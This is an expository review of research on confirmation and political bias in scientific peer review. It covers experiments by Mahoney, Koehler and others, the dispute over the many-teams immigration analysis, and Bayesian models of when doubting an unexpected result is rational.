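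The small groups are the most serious of these problems. By the conversion used for the later experiments, the gap in the methods ratings is about 0.8 standard deviations, twice the gap in orthopaedics, but the margin of error runs from almost zero to about 1.6. With 12 referees in one group and 14 in the other, a gap has to be about 0.8 standard deviations to reach significance. If the true gap were 0.4, an experiment of this size would detect it about one time in six, and the measured gap would then be at least twice the true one. Mahoney's figures are therefore probably too high, even if he was right about the direction.

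Boudreau also points out, correctly, that one group may by chance have had harsher referees than another, and that Mahoney published nothing to show that the groups were alike. The p-values already allow for bad luck in random assignment, but not for the overlap among Mahoney's four significant ratings, which are not four separate pieces of evidence. Among referees who read the agreeable or disagreeable version, the ratings of the methods and the recommendations had a correlation of 0.94. Mahoney suspected a "halo effect", in which one overall impression affects every item on the form. If so, each referee's ratings reflect a single verdict.

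Mahoney's low agreement figures are not a reliable measure of how much the referees agreed. He reported an agreement of 0.03 for the methods and 0.30 for the recommendation, while the referees had predicted about 0.7 for both. He used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the things being rated, in this case the five versions. Recalculating the figures from his tests of whether the versions differed gives the same values to two decimal places. But the methods section was the same in all five versions, so its figure would have been near zero even if the referees had agreed about it. The figure for the recommendation reached 0.30 only because the results pushed referees in the same direction. Cicchetti remarks that when referees share a bias, their agreement goes up while the validity of their judgments goes down. All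 of the agreement that Mahoney measured could come from shared bias.

Boudreau is nonetheless right that the referees differed greatly. Their ratings of the methods in the version whose result disagreed with them had a standard deviation of 2.4, compared with about 2.2 if they had picked one of the four grades at random.

Boudreau's point about beliefs is fair, because Mahoney inferred them from the journal the referees reviewed for rather than measuring them. At least one referee probably did welcome evidence against rewards. This referee, who had seen no results, wrote that the only findings worth publishing would be ones in which the rewarded children got worse. But such referees would have made Mahoney's gap smaller, so wrong guesses about some referees' beliefs could hardly have created the apparent confirmation preference.

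A bigger problem is that Mahoney tested only one side of the dispute. The result that contradicted the referees' views may have looked odd to any psychologist, in which case a referee with no stake in behaviourism might have marked it down too. To rule this out, he would have had to send the same two versions to people who thought that rewards do harm, and see whether they preferred the opposite result.

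### Believers and sceptics read the same telepathy experiment

Jonathan Koehler ran such an experiment in 1993 on parapsychology, where people on both sides are easy to find. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about his paper, he took names from parapsychological and sceptical organisations and wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. He asked each to evaluate an invented report of a ganzfeld experiment. This is a standard test of telepathy in which a "receiver" in mild sensory isolation tries to identify a picture that a "sender" is looking at elsewhere.

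Koehler varied both the result and the quality of the experiment. In the good version, the experimenters used better methods to randomise the pictures, separate the sender and receiver, and keep the right answers from the judges. Some parapsychologists received a report without results. Everyone answered nine questions on a seven-point scale and then wrote comments.

Sceptics and believers in telepathy both gave better ratings to the experiment whose result they agreed with. Unlike in Mahoney's study, one group agreed with a null result. The sceptics rated the failed telepathy experiment above the successful one, so their preference for results that confirmed their beliefs must have outweighed any preference for positive results.

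The sceptics also favoured their own side more than the parapsychologists did, though the difference was significant only at the 10% level. If that difference is real, either a positive result in itself counted slightly against a paper or the sceptics had the stronger confirmation preference. Both are plausible for telepathy, since an outsider might find a successful telepathy experiment suspicious, and people who join a sceptical organisation presumably care about the subject more than most.

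Most of the written comments were critical, and the good experiment did not attract significantly fewer criticisms than the bad one. The sceptics criticised the good experiment less than the bad one, while the parapsychologists criticised both about equally. So compared with the parapsychologists, the sceptics gave scores that depended more on the result but comments that depended more on quality. The blog post suggests that sceptics who had already given a low mark could not find detailed reasons for it. Another possibility is that people who know ganzfeld experiments well can find fault with any of them.

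Koehler's groups were not much larger than Mahoney's. Only 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied, roughly 74 and 39 people, so about ten sceptics rated each version. Like Mahoney, Koehler inferred reviewers' beliefs from membership. This is less of a weakness in his design, because few people who believe in telepathy join a sceptical organisation, and because a flaw shared by both groups could not make their ratings move in opposite directions.

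In Koehler's other experiment, 297 science students also rated research reports more favourably when they agreed with the conclusions. According to *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students’ Reasoning*, an article on the teaching of statistics, the difference did not come from harsh criticism of the reports they disagreed with. Koehler concluded that scientists tend to assume a study was done properly if they agree with its findings, and become sceptical if they don't. This would also explain Mahoney's finding about the typing error, since a reader who trusts a paper has no reason to check whether eight is divisible by three. Koehler also argued that judging a study partly by its result can be sound Bayesian reasoning, though this defence applies better to studies of telepathy than to studies of puzzles and prizes.

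### Astrology and homeopathy

Other researchers picked a subject that nearly all their judges would reject, so they didn't need to find two opposing camps. Leonard Goodstein and Karen Brazis did this in 1970, using astrology as the subject and psychologists as the judges, and Cicchetti cites their paper among earlier work on confirmatory bias. Hergovich, Schott and Burger also used astrology in *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion* (2010), and presented their findings as further evidence of confirmation bias within scientific psychology.

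We can safely assume that most psychologists don't believe in astrology, but how they judge papers about it is a poor guide to ordinary refereeing. A referee has far better grounds for doubting that the stars shape personality than for doubting that prizes reduce a child's interest in puzzles. Some of the penalty for a paper that supports astrology is therefore reasonable, and an experiment in which all the judges are disbelievers can't measure how much.

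Practitioners of alternative therapies often complain that orthodox journals won't publish their work. Edzard Ernst and Karl Resch published a blinded experiment on reviewer bias in 1994. In 2000 they reported another, with the nutrition expert John Garrow, which Geoff Watts described in *Times Higher Education*. They invented a short, sound report of a placebo-controlled trial of an appetite suppressant. In one version the treatment was hydroxycitrate, which they presented as an orthodox drug, and in the other it was homeopathic sulphur.

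Garrow edited the *European Journal of Clinical Nutrition* and used its headed paper to ask for reviews. The team invented a research institute in Vienna and made up authors by changing the initials of real scientists there. One of Garrow's regular referees became suspicious after hearing that colleagues had received almost the same paper.

The referees rated the homeopathic trial significantly lower for importance, on a scale from "trivial even if true" to "major contribution to knowledge in the field". They also scored eight separate aspects of the paper, including its methods, discussion and reliability, and the two versions did not differ significantly on any of them. Garrow was surprised that the overall gap was so small. He thought a good trial of an unconventional treatment had a good chance of acceptance at an orthodox journal, and that journals published few such trials because researchers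 ran few of them.

A referee who took the scale's words "even if true" seriously should have rated the homeopathic trial as more important, because a homeopathic remedy that really suppressed appetite would upset a good deal of pharmacology, whereas one more working drug would not. The lower score therefore seems to reflect disbelief in the result, which referees could not express elsewhere on the form because the methods gave no grounds for complaint.

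Mahoney's referees rated a paper's methods lower when they disliked its result. Ernst, Resch and Garrow detected no similar effect on their referees' ratings of methods. They varied the treatment instead of the result, so their experiment doesn't show how the same referees would have rated a trial in which homeopathy failed. They also assumed the referees doubted homeopathy instead of sorting them by belief.

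There is little evidence on how referees treat unconventional treatments. Marusic's *Science behind reviewing* summarises a systematic review of research on biomedical peer review, which included two studies that compared referees' treatment of conventional and unconventional interventions. One found a bias against the unconventional intervention and the other did not. Any such bias is probably modest or depends on the setting.

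### Asking people what they believe first

In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 participants what they expected a study to find before giving them the research report. This is more reliable than inferring beliefs from a journal or a membership list. Participants whose belief the report confirmed rated its methods more highly and found its results more obvious, important and interesting.

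It is odd that participants found belief-confirming results both more obvious and more valuable, because people usually find an obvious result less interesting. Referees often dismiss a paper by calling its findings obvious, so confirmation could count against a paper if it made the findings seem obvious without making them seem valuable. The joint increase supports Mahoney's idea of a halo, in which agreement raises every rating at once.

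Asking for a prediction could exaggerate the effect, because someone who has just written down what a study will find has a small stake in being right, which a referee opening a manuscript may not have. The participants were also judging a report for an experiment rather than refereeing for a journal, so they had no reputation for fairness to protect.

Training does not seem to protect much against the influence of prior beliefs. Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Preexisting Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates’ Evaluations*, compared how undergraduates and psychological scientists judged hypothetical studies of varying design and strength. Both groups recognised weak results from correlational studies, which only observe that two things go together, but only the scientists (graduate students and faculty) recognised weak results from experiments. Yet prior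 beliefs about the hypotheses influenced the scientists' evaluations more than the undergraduates'.

This may be because scientists have firmer opinions about psychological hypotheses, having spent years reading and arguing about them. Editors choose referees for that experience, so a paper on whether rewards undermine interest will usually go to someone who has already taken a side.

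## Political and social agreement in judging research

Abramowitz, Gomes and Abramowitz (1975), in *Publish or Politic*, tested whether referees' politics affect their verdicts two years before Mahoney's experiment, which he thought was the first of its kind. They wrote a short report comparing the psychological well-being of student political activists with that of other students. In a second version, they swapped the two groups throughout the results and discussion, so that a finding favorable to the activists became unfavorable. They classed referees as either more or less politically liberal and sent each referee one version. Some of the referees were specialists in the area. The referees knew they were taking part in a study, but thought it was about the usefulness of a rating form.

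In their summary of earlier experiments, Borjas and Breznau (2026) say in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* that left-leaning psychologists rated the report significantly better when its results favoured the activists. Abramowitz and his colleagues were more cautious. They concluded that a referee's politics sometimes biased the verdict on whether to publish, but found little sign of bias in the ratings on specific criteria of scientific quality.

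Mahoney's referees, by contrast, marked down the methods. Abramowitz and his colleagues thought that bias depends on how personally involved a referee feels, which would explain the difference. Mahoney's behaviourists were reading an attack on techniques they used in their own work, whereas few psychologists had much at stake in the mental health of student protesters. In the homeopathy experiment, as in Abramowitz's, the overall judgment was lower but there was no detectable difference on the separate items. A form with narrow questions may hold referees to the evidence on each item, but it gives little protection against bias if the editor mainly reads the recommendation.

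### Permission to do a study

Ceci, Peters and Plotkin (1985) ran the test at an earlier stage, the ethics review that university researchers must pass before they can study people. They had ethics boards judge proposals to study discrimination, which were identical except for the group that might be suffering it. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023), which Ceci co-wrote, reports that the boards were more likely to reject a proposal to test for discrimination against white men than against women and minorities. The boards justified their rejections with reasonable-sounding objections, such as a small sample, which they did not apply consistently.

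The boards in this experiment decided whether a study could be done, not whether it could be published. They had no results to react to, only a question and perhaps a guess at the answer. Their decisions are arguably more serious than a referee's, because a study that never takes place leaves no manuscript, so a later count of unpublished work would miss it.

Ethics boards are supposed to consider harm, and a board might sincerely fear that evidence of discrimination against white men would be used against minorities. If so, it should have given that reason instead of objecting to the sample size, since a sample too small to detect discrimination against one group is also too small to detect it against another.

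Clark and colleagues define scientific censorship as obstructing an idea for reasons other than low scientific quality. They concede that a single case is almost impossible to prove, because nobody can see how the same methods would have been judged with a different conclusion. Some authors wrongly blame politics when their paper deserved rejection, and some reviewers don't notice that politics affected their view of the sample size. Experiments can compare reviews of two versions of a paper that differ only in their conclusions, but they measure bias in the average reviewer and can't show whether a particular author was treated unfairly.

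### Refugees, robots and women in science

In *Ideological biases in research evaluations?*, Finseraas, Midtbøen and Thorbjørnsrud (2022) had Norwegian researchers evaluate two invented studies. One was a randomised trial of meetings between ethnic Norwegians and newly arrived refugees, and the other was an interview-style study of robots in the care of old people. In a later talk, *Ideologiske skjevheter i (trygde)forskningen*, Finseraas said that the trial's conclusion varied at random, so that some researchers read that the participants' attitudes had become more liberal after the meetings and others read that they had become less liberal.

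Researchers who read the less liberal conclusion rated the same trial as lower in quality and less important. The conclusion made no such difference when the research was about robots, a less political subject. Finseraas interprets this to mean that the researchers used the conclusion, which he considers irrelevant, to judge the quality of the research.

The trial doesn't fully separate a preference for positive results from a preference for belief-confirming ones, though. A finding that meetings make people more liberal towards refugees pleases the left, but it also shows that the meetings worked, so a referee who merely liked successful interventions would have preferred the same version. The robot study helps to rule this out only to the extent that one of its conclusions was also a success and the other a failure.

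If the gap is mostly political, the average probably understates the typical researcher's preference. Finseraas reports that 82% of Norwegian social scientists support one of four left-of-centre parties, against 44% of the electorate. Suppose that those 82% welcomed the liberal conclusion and the other 18% disliked it just as much. By the formula for mixed groups of referees, the average gap would then be 64% of the typical researcher's preference (82 minus 18), because the minority's preference would offset part of the majority's.

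Handley, Smith and colleagues ran three experiments in 2015 on research about bias against women in science. In one, university faculty read a real abstract that reported such bias. Inside Higher Ed reports that men in science and engineering departments rated it lower than men in other departments did, while male and female faculty outside science and engineering did not differ significantly. Because the faculty judged only one version, the experiment can't show whether the men in science and engineering would have preferred the opposite finding or were harsher about this kind of research.

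Another of the experiments did have two versions, but the judges were 303 members of the public. According to The Conversation, women rated the research as better when the abstract reported bias rather than none, although the methods were identical, and men leaned the other way. This is evidence of a symmetrical preference among people who don't review papers, but the experiment on academics couldn't have detected one.

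*People react more positively to female- than to male-favoring sex differences*, a replication by Stewart-Williams and colleagues (2022), found that members of the public responded less warmly to fictitious popular-science articles about a sex difference when it favoured men than when it favoured women. The articles covered only drawing ability and how often people lie, and the researchers doubt that the results generalise to more important traits such as intelligence.

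This report has no comparable experiment with referees for research on race, but it does have testimony. More than three quarters of the scholars of colour interviewed for *Objectivity interrogation of racial scholarship in psychology and management* recalled what the paper calls ideological pushback, such as a suggestion that their work had a political agenda. One interviewee's colleagues warned against injecting "your own prejudices" into the research. These accounts suggest that suspicion does not fall only on conservative conclusions. But, like a conservative's account of an unfair rejection, they cannot show how colleagues would have treated the same study by someone else or with another result.

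### What academics say they would do

Surveys have attracted more attention than experiments. In 2012 Yoel Inbar and Joris Lammers published a survey asking social psychologists how politics would affect their decisions. According to The College Fix, a news site about universities, just over 37% said they would favour hiring a liberal over an equally qualified conservative. Smaller percentages said a "conservative perspective" would count against a paper or grant proposal they were reviewing.

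In *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Uwe Peters cites four surveys, including Inbar and Lammers's, in which many academics openly said they were willing to discriminate against colleagues with opposing political views. He thinks people admit this so readily because there is no strong social norm against political discrimination, as there is against discrimination by race or sex.

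Referees' behaviour is hard to infer from these answers. Some respondents presumably hide a bias they know they have. Others may be scrupulous enough to admit a slight bias and then review fairly, partly because they are on guard against it. The term "conservative perspective" is also ambiguous, since it could mean an unwelcome finding or a paper that reads like advocacy, which a referee might mark down whichever side it took. The figure people usually quote, 37%, is about hiring, not manuscripts.

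Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, studied which conclusions psychologists consider off limits. They first interviewed 41 scholars and drew up a list of ten, including the claims that evolution gave men and women different psychological characteristics, that academia discriminates against Black people, and that the social sciences discriminate against conservatives. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 professors to respond, and 470 did.

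For each of the ten statements, some professors were completely certain that it was true and others were completely certain that it was false. Professors who were more confident that the taboo conclusions were true said they were more reluctant to share their views. Tenured professors, whom universities can rarely dismiss, were as afraid of the consequences as untenured ones.

If those professors do keep quiet, the field will look more united than it is. Referees judge what is already known partly by what their colleagues say openly, so even a referee with no political feelings could penalise a taboo finding for contradicting a consensus that is much weaker in private.

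In the same survey, most professors opposed suppressing research on moral grounds, and most felt contempt for colleagues who petition journals to retract papers for moral reasons. Younger, female and more left-leaning professors were more hostile to controversial research. The earlier review by Clark, Jussim and colleagues mentions surveys in the US, the UK and Canada in which between 9% and 25% of academics, and 43% of doctoral students, supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who report controversial findings. These results are compatible, since the supporters are a minority, but an author with three referees can get a hostile report if just one of them belongs to that minority.

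Only about one professor in ten answered the 2024 survey. The respondents resembled psychology faculty in general in age, sex, rank and politics, but the most frightened professors may well have ignored an email asking for their views on race and intelligence.

Some journals now openly state that they may reject a paper because its conclusions could harm people. Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues name *Nature Human Behaviour* as one that has adopted such a policy or argued for it. Whatever the merits of the policy, a declared rule lets an author contest the judgment about harm, which isn't possible when a referee who dislikes the conclusion just gives the methods a 4 instead of a 6.

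### One question, 71 teams

Politics can also affect a study before any referee sees it. Borjas and Breznau looked for this effect in data from an earlier project that Breznau had helped to run. In that project, 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as pensions and housing. Each team first reproduced a published study that had found no effect, then extended it as it saw fit. The teams produced 1,253 estimates.

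Before the teams worked with the data, the organisers asked each researcher how tough or relaxed immigration laws should be, on a scale from 0 (toughest) to 6 (most relaxed). Nearly half chose 5 or 6, 7.7% chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0. Borjas and Breznau classified a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members chose 5 or 6, and as anti-immigration if at least one chose 1 or 2.

| Team's view of immigration | Teams | Average estimate | Gap from moderate teams after adjustment | Average score from other researchers |
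|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 31 | 0.014 | +0.027 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | – | 0.35 |
| Anti | 9 | −0.019 | −0.057 | 0.03 |

An estimate of 0.014 means that when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point, the probability that someone supports the programmes rises by 1.4 points. The raw averages for pro- and anti-immigration teams are close, but after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' size, experience and mix of disciplines, the gap grew to 0.085 (p = 0.008). About two thirds of that gap came from combinations of five design decisions, such as whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly arrivals, and which countries to include. A reasonable analyst could have made any of these choices, so the teams didn't need to falsify anything to get different results.

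The original project had reached the opposite conclusion. According to *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), more than 95% of the variation in results remained unexplained even after the organisers had coded every identifiable decision. Borjas and Breznau say the earlier analysis missed the link because it held constant the design decisions through which ideology affects the estimate. They are right in principle. Comparing only coaches who choose the same tactics, for example, would miss any effect that a coach's temperament has on match results through tactics.

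Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the figures but disputed their interpretation. They object mainly to the adjustment for discipline, which compares teams with others of the same disciplinary make-up. Four teams were each alone in their category, so their 80 estimates, which contradicted the ideology hypothesis, dropped out of the calculation. When Auspurg and Brüderl put the four teams back, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It was also not significant when they used the original project's outcome measure and weighting.

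In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied that the alleged coding error doesn't exist and that nothing in the comment requires them to change their conclusions. They ran 883 combinations of their models and found an effect in 88% of them at the looser 10% significance threshold. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 models, and 81 showed no significant effect, according to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post on the dispute. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants. The results differ so much because the two pairs varied different things, and running more models doesn't make a finding more reliable if they all share a questionable choice.

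The critics have the stronger case on the estimates. The link is nearly invisible in the raw data, appears only after adjusting for discipline and disappears when four omitted teams are added back. It may be real, but these data don't establish it. Borjas and Breznau themselves called their analysis exploratory and noted that only nine teams were anti-immigration. They also suspected that some researchers had disguised restrictive views because they knew the organisers would see their answers.

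This dispute matters less for the scores in the last column, because they are simple averages. Four or five other participants judged each team's design anonymously, from a written description of the model that left out its results. The typical moderate team scored about two thirds of a standard deviation above the typical pro-immigration team.

Assigning designs to reviewers at random cancels out differences between them, but not a leaning that most of them share, and most of these reviewers leaned pro-immigration. Random assignment therefore doesn't show that political bias had no effect on the averages, although Borjas and Breznau say it does. A better argument against bias is that the reviewers couldn't see the results. The lowest marks also went to the pro-immigration teams, so there is no sign that reviewers favoured their own side.

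The referees seem to have favoured conventional research designs. These tended to reproduce the published null result and got the best scores, while less conventional designs from either political camp scored worse. Borjas and Breznau warn that the conventional designs are not necessarily closer to the truth. Hiding the results therefore doesn't stop referees from leaning towards established findings if the established methods tend to produce them. Borjas and Breznau also expect AI to make it much easier for motivated researchers to search for a design that gives the answer they want, though they think AI might also learn to detect the practice.

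### Politically uniform fields

Six social scientists, including José Duarte and Lee Jussim, argued in 2015 that psychology reviews its own work badly because nearly everyone in the field is on the left. Referees who like a study's conclusion have little reason to look for flaws in the study, and no one will look for them if every available referee likes the conclusion. Honeycutt and Jussim (2020) developed the argument in *A Model of Political Bias in Social Science Research*. They see no reason to think that social scientists are immune to the group loyalties they study in others, and think these loyalties do the most damage in a politically uniform field.

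Jussim and colleagues (2023) guess that proper scrutiny of politicised topics breaks down when one side outnumbers the other by about three to one. They call this speculation and say that the necessary minority might be anywhere from 15% to 35%. Simple arithmetic gives no reason to expect a sharp threshold. If an editor picks three referees at random, the chance that at least one comes from the minority is 73% when the minority is 35% of the field, 58% when it is 25%, and 39% when it is 15%. In the 2024 survey, 7.4% of psychology professors placed themselves to the right of centre, which gives a chance of about 21%. An editor can make up for much of this decline by choosing referees who disagree.

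Ditto and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, combined 51 experiments in which people judged otherwise identical information that either supported or challenged their politics. Liberals and conservatives favoured their own side to a similar degree. Baron and Jost (2018), in *False Equivalence*, objected that this conclusion doesn't follow from the experiments. Ditto and colleagues (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, replied that they had included only studies in which both groups judged nearly identical, carefully manipulated material, because such studies allow the strongest inferences about bias.

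The participants were mostly not academics, so the result applies to referees only by analogy. If it does apply, it supports Duarte's side more than it weakens it. Equal bias on left and right means that referees' preferences would largely cancel out in a balanced group but not in a one-sided one. The finding does count against the claim that left-wing academics are unusually biased, or that a field dominated by conservatives would review more fairly.

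Evidence from replication, in which a new team repeats a study to see whether the result holds, is harder for Duarte's side to explain. Reinero and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge from the abstracts the political slant of nearly 200 psychology studies that other researchers had repeated. *Researchers' Politics Don't Undermine Their Scientific Results*, their article for Scientific American, reports that a study's slant was not linked to whether its result held up. If referees had been accepting weak studies with liberal conclusions and demanding more of conservative ones, the liberal findings should have failed more often.

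That counts against a large double standard in what psychology journals publish, though the test is rough because many psychology experiments have hardly any political content for a referee to like or dislike. Reinero and colleagues could also study only results that had passed review, so their test leaves out findings that referees rejected or that researchers were afraid to submit. If politics mainly affects which questions researchers ask and which answers they send in, the published liberal findings could replicate well and still give a lopsided picture.

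## When it is rational to doubt a result one did not expect

Jonathan Koehler found that believers and sceptics about telepathy each gave better marks to the result they agreed with. He did not conclude that they were reasoning badly, because he argued that an unexpected result is itself evidence of a flawed study. The Slate Star Codex blog post *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives an everyday example. A friend reports seeing a coyote outside her house in Berkeley, which is easy to believe because coyotes live in the hills nearby. If she reported a polar bear, most of us would suspect that she had seen a large dog, although her eyesight is the same in both cases.

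Koehler put the argument in Bayesian terms, in which a belief is a probability. The prior is the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two:

posterior = prior × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true) ÷ (overall probability of the evidence)

A referee who applies Bayes' rule only to the hypothesis has no way to judge how good the evidence is. Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024) explain in *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning* that Koehler's model adds a prior about the reliability of the source, so the referee updates beliefs about the hypothesis and the source at once.

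### A worked example

Suppose a referee thinks a hypothesis has a 0.9 probability of being true and, after reading the methods, thinks the study testing it has a 0.8 probability of being sound. A sound study gives the correct result 95% of the time, and a flawed one does so 50% of the time. The study's result then contradicts the hypothesis.

| | Prior | Chance of a contrary result | Prior × chance |
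|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis true, study sound | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.036 |
| Hypothesis true, study flawed | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| Hypothesis false, study sound | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.076 |
| Hypothesis false, study flawed | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to 0.212, the overall probability of a contrary result. The two rows with a sound study make up 0.112 of that, so the probability that the study is sound falls from 0.8 to 0.53. The two rows with a true hypothesis make up 0.126, so the probability that the hypothesis is true falls from 0.9 to 0.59. If the result had matched the referee's expectation, the probability that the study is sound would have risen to 0.87, and the probability that the hypothesis is true to 0.98.

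So two referees who read the same methods can reasonably differ in their confidence in a study once they know its result. The model also predicts that an unwelcome result will lower a referee's confidence much more than a welcome one will raise it, because the referee expected the welcome result. The recommendations of Mahoney's referees fit this pattern, though their methods ratings fit it less well.

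How much a referee should doubt an unexpected result depends on how strong the referee's prior is. A referee who gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.6 should lower the probability that a study contradicting it is sound only from 0.80 to 0.77, and one who gives it 0.5 should not lower it at all. Someone who is 99.9% sure that telepathy doesn't exist should lower the probability that a successful telepathy experiment is sound to 0.29, and should remain 99.4% sure. Koehler's argument therefore justifies distrust of a telepathy paper much better than distrust of an ordinary trial.

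Rational doubt about unexpected results is an even weaker defence of preferring positive results. Surgeons disagreed about the question in the invented antibiotic trial, so doubts based on their prior beliefs should have largely cancelled out, yet referees still gave the positive version a higher methods score.

### Counting one result twice

After lowering the probability that the study is sound to 0.53, the referee may think, "This study is probably not much good, so I shouldn't let it change my mind," and use the lower figure to work out what the result means for the hypothesis. The referee then gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.76 instead of 0.59.

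That is a mistake, because the calculation that gave 0.59 already allowed for a flawed study. The referee has used the same result twice, first to discredit the study and then, because the study is discredited, to protect the hypothesis. With soundness at 0.8, a contrary result is 6.1 times as likely if the hypothesis is false as if it is true, but with soundness at 0.53 it is only 2.8 times as likely. If the referee keeps repeating the adjustment, the probability of the hypothesis rises to 0.85, then to 0.89, and eventually returns to 0.9, its value before the study.

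Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, described this error after an experiment on students who strongly supported or opposed the death penalty. Both groups read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Each group rated the study on its own side as the better one (biased assimilation) and reported being more convinced than before, which widened the gap between the groups (polarisation). Lord and his colleagues thought any creature has to read new evidence in the light of what it already believes, so they did not object to the students' doing this. The students' "sin", in a passage that Pilgrim and colleagues quote, was to use the evidence they had judged in this way "to bolster the very theory or belief" that had shaped the judgment.

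In the worked example, a referee can reasonably rate two studies differently, but cannot reasonably become surer of the hypothesis after reading both. Suppose the referee starts by giving the hypothesis 0.9, then reads one contrary study and one agreeable study that looked equally good beforehand. A referee who updates correctly will put the soundness of the contrary study at 0.35 and that of the agreeable one at 0.82, each lower than if it had been read alone, because the other counts against it. The hypothesis will stay at exactly 0.9 because the two results cancel out. A referee who counts the results twice will go up to 0.96 if the contrary study comes first and 0.98 if it comes second, and a sceptic who makes the same mistake will move just as far in the other direction.

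Pilgrim and colleagues suggest that people make a related mistake because their memory is limited. After a result comes in, beliefs about the hypothesis and about the source depend on each other, since the source is more likely to be reliable if the hypothesis is true. People can't keep track of every such link, because 300 yes-or-no beliefs would take about 10^90 separate probabilities, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. People who forget the links and store each belief separately need only 600.

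The shortcut makes people overconfident in sources that agree with one another or with them. Suppose a referee is undecided about a hypothesis and gives a lab a 0.8 probability of being reliable, with the same 95% and 50% as before. The lab then publishes three papers in favour of the hypothesis. A referee who remembers that the papers all depend on the same lab should still give the hypothesis a 3.4% chance of being false. One who updates correctly on each paper but forgets this between papers will put the chance at about 0.3%. The second referee makes no obvious error on any one paper, so looking at single reviews wouldn't reveal the problem.

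### When people can reasonably move apart

Other models do allow reasonable people to polarise. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out which sets of beliefs make this possible. If two people agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, and nothing else affects the evidence, it must move them both in the same direction. But they can move in opposite directions if another factor also affects the evidence and they disagree about that factor.

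Jern and colleagues show how this could explain the death penalty experiment. Suppose Alice gives deterrence a probability of 0.8, but thinks that most experts disagree with her and that researchers tend to find what they expect. Bob gives deterrence 0.2 and also thinks that most experts disagree with him. When Alice reads the two conflicting studies, she can attribute the one that contradicts her to the researchers' bias, and find the one that supports her more convincing because it goes against the supposed consensus. Bob can do the same. With the figures Jern and colleagues chose, Alice moves from 0.80 to 0.88 and Bob moves from 0.20 to 0.12, without either making a mistake. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the students thought like this, only that the experiment can't rule it out.

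This excuse is less available to referees, because they are the experts. A behaviourist who reviews for a behaviourist journal can't easily suppose that the journal's authors are biased against behaviourism. A dissenter, such as a conservative in a mostly left-wing field, could use the excuse more plausibly.

Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, go further and question whether even-handedness is the right standard. They reject the "neutral evidence principle", which holds that equally strong evidence on both sides should leave everyone's beliefs unchanged. Readers learn about most research from other people's reports, and a surprising report rightly lowers their trust in whoever wrote it, so readers with different expectations can disagree about how strong the same report is. Hahn and Harris cite a simulation by Erik Olsson in which agents learned both from the world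 and from one another, and judged one another's reliability by what they said. Some ended up believing something false and distrusting everyone who disagreed, but most reached the truth. Hahn and Harris would call a way of reasoning biased only if it leads people away from the truth on average and a better method exists.

A counterargument is that reasonable people shouldn't be able to predict polarisation. In standard Bayesian theory, your current belief has to equal the average of the beliefs you might hold later, weighted by their probability. The referee in the worked example passes this test, because the weighted average of the two possible posteriors, 0.59 and 0.98, is the prior of 0.9. A referee who counts results twice can expect an average of 0.94 before the study arrives. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, points out that the standard assumptions rule out predictable polarisation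 whatever the background beliefs, including those that Jern and colleagues describe. He still thinks predictable polarisation can be rational, but gives up the standard assumptions to defend that view.

Polarisation may also be less common than the argument about it suggests. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a later study, found that people who read mixed evidence only occasionally move from a moderate position to a more extreme one. Polarisation looks more frequent if people who start out neutral and form a moderate opinion are also counted, but they are a different case.

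### What the doubt entitles a referee to do

Koehler's argument justifies some overall doubt about an unexpected result. A referee may tell the editor that the result is hard to believe, ask to see the data, or suggest that the authors replicate the study before publication. The argument doesn't justify giving the methods section a lower mark. An unexpected result makes it more likely that the study has faults the manuscript doesn't show, such as a coding error or a mix-up between the two groups. But the manuscript does report the randomisation procedure and the sample size, and these are no worse in the version with a null result.

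A referee could reply that the question on the form is about how good the methods were, not how well the authors described them, and that hidden faults are relevant to that. This is a fair reading of a vague question, but the editor can see the result too and can't tell how much of a low mark comes from the design and how much from the result. If the editor takes the low mark as an independent reason to distrust the result, the result has again counted twice, once in the referee's mark and once in the editor's judgment. The referee could avoid the problem by marking only the visible design and stating any suspicion separately.

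There is a better case for checking unwelcome papers more closely, which the philosopher Thomas Kelly defended in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). According to *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021), he contrasts this habit with dogmatism, which means dismissing contrary evidence unexamined because one is sure of the answer. Someone who examines the evidence closely and finds a real fault has a good reason not to be persuaded. Kelly also appeals to how scientists normally work, since it makes sense to spend more time on findings that don't fit.

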